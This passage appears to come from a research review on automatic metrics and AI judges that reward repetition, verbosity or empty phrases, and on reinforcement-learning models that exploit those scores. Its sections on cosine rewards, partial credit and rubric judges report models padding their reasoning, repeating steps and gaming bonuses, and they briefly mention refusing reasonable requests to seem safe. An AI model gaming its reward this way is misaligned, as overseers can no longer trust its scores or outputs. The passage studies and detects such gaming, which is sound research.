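In a related test, He and colleagues built nonsense text by randomly combining the ten most common four-token phrases in their Wikipedia data. The text had a GPT-2 perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real passages. Using a pool of 100 phrases produced less repetition and a perplexity of 18.2. Those phrases were also less common on average, so repetition may not account for the whole difference.

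### Matching each word to its closest partner

BERTScore, the second most common score in summarisation papers, compares a candidate text's tokens with a reference's instead of using the text's probability. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. To calculate precision, it finds the most similar reference token for each candidate token and averages the similarities. To calculate recall, it matches each reference token to the most similar candidate token and averages in the same way.

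BERTScore has no equivalent of clipping, because several candidate tokens can match the same reference token. In the ferry example, the reference is "the ferry sank near Oslo" and the candidate is "the ferry sank off Bergen". If, for illustration, identical words have a similarity of 1, "off" and "near" 0.7, and "Bergen" and "Oslo" 0.8, then precision and recall are both 0.90. If the candidate repeats "the ferry sank", each of the three added words matches a reference word with a similarity of 1, so precision rises to 0.94. Recall stays at 0.90, and F1 rises to 0.92.

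In real text, a repeated word's vector differs from the original's because each vector depends on the neighbouring words. He and colleagues included BERTScore in their study and did not list it as failing the repetition test. This doesn't prove that BERTScore resists copies, because they repeated whatever came last, whereas the ferry example repeats the words that match best. The formula allows repetition to raise the score, but how much a real text could gain is an open question.

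### Empty phrases and factual consistency

Other scorers estimate whether a source document supports a summary. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tried to raise six such scores with phrases that contain no facts. They looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries and chose the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary entails information in the document.

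On four of the six metrics (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck), these phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as having a person correct its factual errors.

In one example, which the researchers chose because it was striking, AlignScore gave a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 a score of 0.33, which rose to 0.76 when an empty assertion was added. Dilution can't fully explain the increase, because averaging 0.33 with a perfect score would give only 0.67. The added words must also have changed the score in some other way, which supports the researchers' view that these metrics respond to superficial cues.

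Ramprasad and Wallace also added a random sentence from the source to summaries that contained errors. On most of the metrics, this raised the score at least as much as correcting the errors did.

Neither trick is strictly repetition, because the added text is new to the summary. He and colleagues' results for UniEval, which asks a model yes-or-no questions about a summary, suggest that wording can matter more than repetition for this type of scorer. The text "Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary", followed by a claim to be relevant, scored 0.905, compared with 0.864 for real summaries. Repeating "Yes" four times scored 0.729.

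Ramprasad and Wallace also prompted GPT-4o mini to rate consistency directly. It was the most resistant scorer in their study, and the empty phrases barely changed its ratings. But it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it rated an unsupported summary above a supported one 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

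### The repetitive-list test

GPT-4o mini was an AI judge in that study. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether such judges reward restatement. They selected 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information. They then put the reworded list before the original, so an answer with five points became one with ten, five of them restatements.

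Each judge compared the padded answer with the original. The researchers counted a failure whenever the judge preferred the padded one.

| Judge | Failures out of 23 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 21 | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 8.7% |

The judges always declared a tie when Zheng and colleagues gave them two identical answers, so they could recognise equal answers. Their failures occurred when the same content appeared twice in different words.

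GPT-4 did much better than the other two, even though it had written the rewordings and might have been expected to favour its own text. However, the sample is small, and two failures in 23 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 28%.

GPT-4 also criticised repetition in another example from the paper, which was not designed to test for it. Asked for three effects of central bank bond purchases, a weak model gave three near-identical lines about increasing the money supply. GPT-4 called the answer repetitive and preferred its rival. This choice was easier than the one in the list test because the repetition was obvious and the rival answer gave three distinct effects.

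All three judges are now obsolete. Their results show that this kind of padding could fool a judge almost every time, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fools a current one.

### Padded answers and later judges

Later studies mostly test for verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets out a common design. A judge compares two answers, a language model lengthens the worse one without improving it, and the judge compares them again. If the verdict changes, the extra length must have influenced it.

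*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges using 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other that added no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and a judge that called every pair a tie would score zero.

A judge could also favour long answers because they are often more complete. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs that each compared a full response with the same response cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was better.

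| Judge | Bias towards the longer of two equivalent answers | Preferred the complete answer to the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges could recognise a more complete answer, but they differed in how they treated extra length that added nothing. Soumik concludes that verbosity bias varies by model family and that people should test the particular judge they plan to use.

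The differences at the bottom of the table are too small to rely on. With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which may be chance. The scores of +0.40 and +0.44 are margins of 20 and 22 pairs, which are much less likely to be chance.

A model wrote the "expanded" answers, and in 16 of the 50 pairs its version was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the longer answer in them was the one without the added filler. The bias score therefore measures preference for length, and only indirectly preference for padding. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and later models may behave differently.

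Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, came closer to testing repetition. They took pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words and added redundant text to one summary in each pair. The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the judges gave only a verdict and a short explanation, the added text raised the padded summary's chance of winning by 4 to 11 percentage points.

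The explanations changed too. Depending on the model, 30% to 55% of them used language that matched the added cue, for instance by treating extra length as extra detail. A reader who checked only the judge's explanation could therefore conclude that the padded summary was more informative.

### Is the preference for length or for repetition?

A repeated sentence makes an answer longer, so a judge that rewards length will also reward repetition. But longer answers may deserve their higher scores, and a simple correlation between length and score can't show whether a judge is rewarding length itself or better answers.

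*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a large correlation between length and rank in medical question answering. When the same judge ranked answers to the same question, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote each answer and the order in which the answers appeared. In simulated consultations, the gain was as much as three places. Longer medical answers may well contain more useful information, so these figures don't show that the judges were wrong.

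*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows that correlations between length and score can be misleading. Six judges graded answers against rubrics. For every judge, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with median correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But two groups of answer sets, averaging about 230 and 520 characters per answer, had almost the same mean scores, at 0.875 and 0.868.

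Their explanation is that within a question, answers that met more of the rubric's criteria also tended to be longer, so the judges were rewarding the criteria rather than the length. This is good but not decisive evidence against a large bonus for length. Different models wrote the short and long answers, so a small bonus could have hidden a difference in quality.

A more direct test is to change a passage's length while keeping its meaning the same. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) did this for judges that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query. The judges tended to give short passages lower scores even when the meaning hadn't changed. Rewriting passages in the active or passive voice made no consistent difference, so the judges weren't reacting to just any change of wording.

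*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates an answer's "information mass", or how much information it contains, from its "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length. Pure repetition makes an answer longer without adding information mass.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length and informativeness separately in judges that compare answers about images. It defines length bias as

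accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 0.20. The study measures informativeness bias in the same way, but compares the answers by how much information they contain instead of by length. The judges had a serious informativeness bias. They were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, but did little better than guessing when the researchers raised that share to 50%.

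A judge with an informativeness bias needn't reward repetition, because a restatement adds no information. It might still do so if it counts a reworded point as a new one, as the judges in the repetitive-list test may have done.

Zheng and colleagues and Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to answers without changing the content, so their results can't be explained by longer answers saying more. But the repetition always made the answers longer, so these experiments can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of length. That would require comparing answers of equal length, some that restate earlier points and some that add irrelevant ones.

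If a judge favors long answers in general, adjusting its results for length can offset that preference, but it also penalizes answers that are long because they are thorough. If the judge instead scores restatements as new points, removing the restatements before judging would be a more precise remedy.

### Do reasoning and different prompts help?

Soumik tried to reduce the bias with two prompts that asked the judge to reason before deciding. The first required step-by-step analysis. For the second, Soumik added a five-part rubric and ran each comparison twice, swapping the positions of the answers and declaring a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The table gives the bias towards the longer of two equivalent answers.

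| Judge | Plain prompt | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The combined prompt increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. GPT-4o went from almost neutral to clearly favouring them. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, by a margin of four pairs.

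Yet the same prompt raised some judges' agreement with human preferences. On 400 ordinary comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Closer agreement with people on ordinary answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge won't reward padding, just as e-rater's close agreement with human readers didn't extend to trick essays.

Tapwal and colleagues found something similar with redundant text. They compared the plain prompt with one that told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. They also designed a stricter procedure in three steps:

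1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and cites the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
2. It scores both summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

| Procedure | Rise in the padded summary's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 4 to 11 points |
| Listed criteria | 9 to 14 points |
| Evidence first | 0 to 2 points |

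Listing the criteria made the judges more susceptible to repetition, even though one criterion was conciseness. A judge that has to comment on completeness may count a restatement as extra coverage and weigh this more heavily than the loss of conciseness. The evidence-first procedure nearly eliminated the effect, perhaps because the judge must cite a specific passage for each claim about quality, and a restatement adds no new evidence.

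Judges following this procedure also declared many more ties. When no text had been added, they called 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs a tie, while judges using the plain prompt almost never did. A tie was the right answer for those pairs, but a judge that often declares ties may be less useful for separating two systems that differ slightly. The procedure also takes several prompts per comparison. The researchers tested it only on summaries and small models, and reported no confidence intervals.

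Reasoning looks more helpful in another study. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen 3 4B as the judge, a small model that can reason at length before answering or answer immediately. In the verbosity test, another model lengthened the worse of two answers. The judge's average robustness score rose from 73.9 without reasoning to 83.5 with it. On the hardest conversations, it rose from 59.5 to 71.9.

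Some of that gain probably has little to do with length, because reasoning also raised the model's accuracy on difficult, unaltered conversations from 60.1% to 78.8%. A judge that is better at finding the right answer will make fewer mistakes of every kind, including on padded pairs. Reasoning took only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as an immediate answer.

These results may conflict less than they appear to. In the test by Jayarao and colleagues, one answer was objectively worse, so a judge that reasoned could find the mistake and ignore the padding. In the other two studies, the answers were equivalent. A judge asked to analyze two equally good answers in detail still has to write something, and the longer answer gives it more to praise.

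Reasoning is therefore most likely to help when padding surrounds a wrong answer, and least likely when two good answers differ only in how often they repeat themselves. The second case matters if developers train a model on the judge's preferences, because even a small advantage for the padded answer can influence many updates.

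## What happens when a model is trained against a score that pays for repetition?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Over many prompts, this is in effect a search for whatever raises the reward.

One common family of training algorithms compares each answer with the average for its group. Suppose a model writes a group of eight answers and a judge gives seven of them 0.60. The eighth makes the same points but restates two of them, and it gets 0.68. The group average is 0.61, so the padded answer is 0.07 above it and the others are 0.01 below. The update makes padding slightly more likely, so the next batch probably contains more of it.

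Training against a score mostly reinforces things the model already does occasionally. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of outputs before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples, and training didn't change that. Language models already repeat themselves sometimes, so training should easily reinforce repetition if the score rewards it.

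Training usually includes a second term that penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. This limits how much the model can exploit a weakness in the score, but the model is still rewarded for exploiting it.

### A reward that made long wrong answers cheaper

Many models now write out a series of working steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how these chains grow during training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long solutions from a stronger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics problems.

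With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the chains grew until many exceeded the length limit, and accuracy fell. The researchers therefore designed a "cosine reward" that depends on both correctness and length. It follows three rules:

- Correct answers earn more than wrong ones.
- Short correct answers earn more than long correct ones.
- Short wrong answers lose more than long wrong ones.

The third rule was meant to make the model think for longer when it was unlikely to be right. If L is the length of the output and L_max the limit, the reward is

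r_end + ½(r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL/L_max)),

where r_start is the reward at length zero and r_end the reward as the length approaches the limit. In the main experiments, the reward ran from 2 down to 1 for correct answers and from −10 up to 0 for wrong ones. An output that hit the limit got −10.

| Length, as a share of the limit | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
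| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The formula scores filler the same as extra thinking. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem. Its expected reward is −7.50 if it stops at 25% of the limit, but −1.20 if it pads its response to 75%, even if the padding doesn't make it more likely to be right.

Extra length lowers the score of a correct answer one tenth as much as it raises the score of a wrong one. Padding therefore raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right is below 10/11, or about 91%, as long as the output stays under the length limit.

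At first the cosine reward worked as intended: it kept length and training accuracy more stable than the simple reward did, and the model performed better on benchmarks. With more training, however, the model began repeating itself to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

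The pressure towards length was strongest when training accuracy was low. The break-even calculation predicts this, since a model that is usually wrong has the most to gain from padding.

### Penalising the repeated tokens

Their remedy was an n-gram penalty. A program checks the output for runs of 40 tokens that have already appeared, and gives a penalty of −0.05 to each token in the later copy but not in the first. A verbatim copy of a 200-token passage therefore loses 10 points, as much as the harshest penalty for a wrong answer. A paraphrase receives no penalty unless it repeats a 40-token run from earlier in the text.

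Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than when subtracted once from the score for the whole answer. They suggest that the more specific feedback made it easier for the model to learn what to avoid. A single deduction from a chain of several thousand tokens lowers the reward for useful steps as well as repeated ones.

A discount factor made this feedback more precise by reducing the influence of later rewards on earlier tokens. With a factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 tokens ahead counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 tokens ahead counts for almost nothing. Most of the penalty then falls on the repeated text and the words just before it. Rewards for correctness need little or no discounting, because an early step may deserve credit for an answer thousands of tokens later.

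The table gives accuracy in percent on four benchmarks. A factor of 1 means no discount.

| Correctness factor | Repetition factor | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

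A mild discount on the repetition penalty gave the best results on three of the four benchmarks, though some differences were small. Discounting correctness to 0.99 left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

The table doesn't show how much the repetition penalty helped, because all the trained models in it had the penalty. To test this, Yeo and colleagues compared two runs with the cosine reward, one with the penalty and one without. The run with the penalty produced shorter reasoning and better benchmark performance. In this case the repetition had made the reasoning longer without helping the model solve problems.

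In another experiment, the researchers kept the penalty but let the reward for a correct answer rise from 0 to 10 as the answer grew longer. The reasoning still became dramatically longer.

### Partial credit for repeated steps

Some rewards give credit for intermediate steps as well as the final answer. This helps when a model almost never solves the whole problem and would otherwise have nothing to learn from. But if every correct step earns credit, the model can restate an easy early step instead of attempting the next one.

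Clay and colleagues tested a step-by-step reward on one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. An AI judge checked each solution for five milestones, from setting up a valid method to subtracting a pair that the method counts twice. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A solution with the correct answer, 117, earned the full reward of 1 regardless of the milestones.

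The milestones' increasing values were meant to stop the model from settling for a few easy steps. The judge marked each milestone only as reached or not reached, so restatements earned nothing extra, as with other yes-or-no rubrics. If the reward had counted each restatement, five copies of the first step would have earned as much as the last milestone.

The researchers also told the judge to flag circular reasoning. A solution that went in circles and didn't reach the correct answer lost 0.3, although the total reward couldn't fall below zero. Reaching the first three milestones earned 0.20, so the penalty cancelled that credit. A solution that reached all five but gave a wrong answer could still keep 0.30 after the penalty. Unlike the 40-token rule, this penalty could apply to paraphrased repetition if the judge recognised it.

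Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training raised this to 10.2% when only the final answer counted and to 92.2% with the step-by-step reward. Clay and colleagues say that models often try to collect partial credit by repeating early steps, but they don't measure how often this happened or compare training with and without the loop penalty. Their results support giving partial credit, at least on this problem, but aren't evidence that the penalty was necessary.

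### Judges with written criteria

For stories, advice and other open-ended tasks, an AI judge often scores each criterion in a rubric, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The danger is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without producing better work.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes three forms of this behaviour. A model can write long answers with little substance to appear complete. It can sacrifice one criterion for another, for example by refusing reasonable requests to seem safe. It can also repeat the rubric's wording without meeting its criteria. Padding by repetition belongs to the first form, which also includes irrelevant detail and empty elaboration. Shan and Shao describe their account as a synthesis of earlier work and don't estimate how common each form is.

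Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measured repetition directly in a story-writing experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B in two ways. The standard method gave each story a single score against a fixed rubric. Their method compared stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and added a new criterion every 100 training steps, with half the total weight on the newest.

The table gives their n-gram repetition score (lower means less repetition) and how often each trained model's stories beat the original model's in comparisons judged by GPT-5.2.

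| Model | Repetition score | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.51 | – |
| Fixed rubric | 13.58 | 57.5% |
| Pairwise, with criteria added gradually | 7.52 | 73.9% |

Training on the fixed rubric increased repetition by 18%, while the new method reduced it by 35%, so more training with an AI judge doesn't have to make a model more repetitive. Human annotators preferred the new method's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

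Motwani and colleagues attribute the increase in repetition under the fixed rubric to models exploiting judges that overlook repeated wording. Their figures fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they don't show that the judge gave repetitive stories higher scores. The fixed-rubric model's choice of words also became more predictable during training, which could have increased repetition even if repetition didn't affect the judge's scores. Repetition wasn't the only problem, since some of the model's stories also contained stray non-English text.

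It's also unclear which part of the new method reduced repetition, because the methods compared for repetition differed in both the scoring and the schedule of criteria. In the pairwise method, a story's reward is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats. The average reward in a group is always one half, so the rewards can't all rise together if every story becomes padded. But if the judge favours padding, a padded story still beats an unpadded one, so the model still has an incentive to pad.

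Changing the criteria before the model learns to exploit them may help. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time, performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

Pairwise scoring also costs more. Eight stories need only eight separate scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for each criterion.

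### How quickly does training find a weakness?

It is usually hard to tell when a model has started exploiting a judge, because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known weaknesses to the reward. One judge scored each answer normally. Another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a specified format.

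The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). The scoring in each run had one weakness, a bonus for a particular feature of the answer. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to get the bonus while its normal score levelled off or fell. The researchers dated the start of this to the point when the score with the bonus had clearly separated from the normal score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

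The odds ratio in the table describes the first 60 steps, before the exploitation began. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
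| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The researchers chose the four features in advance, so none of this was repetition or any other kind of verbosity. The bonus was also all or nothing, so using a rewarded word ten times earned no more than using it once. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the reward hacking in ordinary rubric-based training is repetition or other verbosity.

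Its findings do suggest how repetition might spread if a judge rewarded it. The model found features sooner when they already tended to occur in successful answers. Once it had found them, features it could easily produce on request spread quickly, while the format, which it produced on request only 66% of the time, spread more slowly. Repetition is very easy to produce, and a model could find it early in training if good answers to a task tend to be long and restate their points. This is an extrapolation from six runs with one small model.

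Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for the start of reward hacking in training logs. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not which part of each score is the bonus. By comparing early and late answers, its best version estimated the starting step with an average error of 20 steps from the reference. Two simpler monitors that examined steps one at a time each missed three of the six cases. Gradual changes such as growing repetition may likewise be easier to spot across a whole run than in a single answer.

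### When a repetition penalty lowers accuracy

Penalising repetition can do more harm than good. In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) trained models to reason more briefly by rewarding correct answers that were shorter than any earlier correct answer to the same problem. In a further experiment, they added a repetition penalty inspired by the one from Yeo and colleagues, subtracting from the reward the share of an answer's tokens that belonged to repeated three-token runs.

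The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on three sets of mathematics problems, from school level to competition level.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Tokens without penalty | Tokens with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.1% | 73.6% | 661 | 404 |
| MATH500 | 81.1% | 73.1% | 2,978 | 2,782 |
| AIME2024 | 26.6% | 17.7% | 8,171 | 6,996 |

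The penalty shortened answers on all three benchmarks but lowered accuracy by about 5, 8 and 9 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suspect the penalty was too strong and suggest trying longer n-grams and a smaller weight.

Three tokens is a very short run for mathematical text. A solution that goes from "x + 2 = 5" to "x + 2 − 2 = 5 − 2" repeats "x + 2" for a good reason. Solutions repeat even more when they check a result or carry an expression into the next line. The 40-token rule would ignore nearly all of this repetition.

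The penalty also meant that HAPO's reward could favour a wrong answer over a correct one. Without the penalty, a correct answer always received at least 0.3 and a wrong one never received more than 0. With it, a correct answer that was 50% longer than the shortest earlier correct answer and had 40% of its tokens in repeated runs would receive −0.1, while a short wrong answer with no repetition would still receive 0.

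The two repetition penalties modified quite different rewards. The cosine reward gave the model a reason to pad its wrong answers, so penalizing repetition corrected a problem the reward had created. HAPO already rewarded brevity, which left less padding to remove and more risk of discouraging useful steps. The two experiments also used different models and penalty sizes, and HAPO's penalty applied to the whole answer, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

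Training for correctness alone can also make answers shorter. When Huang and colleagues removed the length reward, the same model's average answer still fell from 7,710 tokens before training to 5,674 afterwards, while average accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.0%. In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, however, rewarding only correctness made the reasoning longer until it reached the length limit. Huang and colleagues suggest that their relatively easy training questions may explain the shorter answers, but they didn't test this.

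## How can repetition be measured in a text?

Every measure of repetition requires choosing what counts as a copy. Of the two repetition penalties in the previous section, one counted only copies of at least 40 tokens, while the other counted every repeated run of three tokens, including ordinary steps in a calculation. Most measures don't detect paraphrases at all.

### Counting repeated n-grams

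The simplest measures count the n-grams in one text:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams,

rep-n = 1 − distinct-n.

"The cat sat" written three times has nine words and eight bigrams (2-grams), but only three different bigrams: "the cat", "cat sat" and "sat the". Distinct-2 is therefore 3/8, or 0.375, and rep-2 is 0.625. For a longer text with little repetition of its own, k copies give a rep-n of about 1 − 1/k, so writing the text twice gives about 0.5.

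The text "the cat sat, the animal took a seat, it was sitting down" also makes one point three times, but its 11 bigrams all differ, so rep-2 is 0. Even rep-1 is only 0.08, because "the" is the only word that occurs twice.

The best n depends on the purpose. Single words recur in all prose, so rep-1 can be high even for good writing. Longer n-grams seldom recur by chance, but changing one word in a copy stops every n-gram that contains it from matching the original. If a writer changes every fourth word of a copy, rep-4 doesn't count any of it as repetition.

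Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use the higher of rep-2 and rep-3 as their repetition score. They trained models on mathematics with several reward models that score each step of a solution. With two of these, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the repetition score approached its maximum of 1. A simple count is enough to detect repetition this severe.

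### Why texts must be the same length

Distinct-n falls as a text gets longer, even without padding, because every word adds to the total but only a new word adds to the number of different words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, sampled 2,000 film subtitles at each of several lengths and found that the score dropped sharply as length increased. It also dropped for artificial text drawn from a fixed distribution of words, where only the length changed.

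They proposed dividing the number of different words, N, by the number expected if someone drew C words at random from a vocabulary of V words:

adjusted distinct-1 = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

For ten dialogue systems, the adjusted score agreed slightly better with human ratings of diversity than the unadjusted score did. The correlation was 0.70 instead of 0.67 on one dataset, and 0.60 instead of 0.56 on another.

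*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the adjusted score as independent of length, but the formula barely corrects for length in a single answer. With a vocabulary of 30,522 words, a 500-word text is expected to contain 496 different words, so the adjustment changes the score by less than 1%. The adjustment matters more for thousands of pooled outputs, since 20,000 words are expected to include 14,700 different ones. Even then, Liu and colleagues found that the adjusted score fell as length increased on data from Twitter.

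Comparing texts of equal length is safer. *SPA* (2026), which measures the diversity of machine-rewritten articles, drops texts of fewer than 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. But cutting hides any repetition near the end of a longer text, as *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) points out. If a model starts repeating itself after 300 words, the first 100 won't show it.

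Another option is to calculate distinct-1 in a moving window of fixed size and average the results. This uses the whole text, but a 50-word window misses a copy that comes 200 words after the original.

### The longest repeated run

Rep-n is an average over the whole text, so one copied paragraph barely affects the score of a long report. If a 1,000-word report has no repeated 4-grams, adding a second copy of one of its 50-word paragraphs raises rep-4 only to about 0.045.

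The longest repeated substring is the longest run of words or characters that occurs at least twice in a text. One way to find its length is to increase n until rep-n reaches zero. The last n with a positive score is the length. If a text is "the cat sat" three times in a row, its longest repeated substring is six words long, because the first six words are the same as the last six. If the two occurrences can't overlap, the length is three words.

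The length of the longest repeated run is good for finding isolated copies, but one inserted word can cut the run in half. It is also the same for two copies of a paragraph as for ten if different text separates the copies each time. *Context Tokens are Anchors* (2026) reports the average and 95th-percentile lengths of repeated runs alongside the maximum. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) instead calculates the share of generation steps in which the new token continues a run of at least L tokens from earlier in the text. This share measures how much of the output consists of long copies.

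### Compression, entropy and Self-BLEU

A compression program such as gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size.

Repetition can be measured by a text's compression ratio, which is its original size divided by its size after compression with gzip. Two copies of a passage compress to little more than the size of one, so the ratio nearly doubles. Adding a paraphrase raises the ratio much less because it shares fewer strings with the original. The ratio is also unreliable for very short texts, where gzip's fixed overhead makes up much of the compressed file.

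*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends the compression ratio because it is quick to calculate and correlates strongly with most n-gram measures. The paper estimates that measures comparing every pair of texts would take 48 to 800 hours on a dataset of about 50,000 instructions.

The ratio also depends on text length. In the same study, 500 news articles averaging 452 words had a ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of each article had a ratio of 2.37, so the full articles looked more repetitive. After the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, both ratios were 2.27.

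Some papers invert the ratio, so that a lower value means more repetition. *LoopGuard* (2026) does this, and classifies an output as a loop only if it has few distinct tokens, compresses unusually well and runs close to the length limit. Requiring all three signs should reduce false alarms.

Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its words:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of the text's words that are word i. Copying a whole text doesn't change these shares, so H stays the same. To register the copy, H has to be divided by log₂ C, the highest entropy possible for a text of C words. "The cat sat" has an entropy of 1.58 whether it occurs once or three times, but the normalised value falls from 1 to 0.5.

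Self-BLEU splits the text into segments, calculates each segment's BLEU score with the other segments as references, and averages the results. A high score means the segments share a lot of wording. The table compares these measures on the cat examples, using single words for entropy and Self-BLEU.

| Measure | "The cat sat" three times | Paraphrased version |
|---|---|---|
| Rep-2 (higher means more repetition) | 0.63 | 0 |
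| Longest repeated run, without overlap | 3 words | 1 word |
| Normalised entropy (lower means more repetition) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Self-BLEU (higher means more repetition) | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, tested three measures by comparing 1,000 chatbot answers with the same answers written out five times. An n-gram measure differed by 0.95 between the two, normalised entropy by 0.4, and Self-BLEU by only 0.1. Their n-gram measure counts the first occurrence of a repeated n-gram as well as the later ones, so it gives higher values than rep-n. Self-BLEU may have differed so little because their version compared single words, many of which ordinary sentences share.

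Five consecutive copies are easy to detect, so the test doesn't show how well any of these measures would find one restated sentence in a long answer.

### Counting only what the reference doesn't repeat

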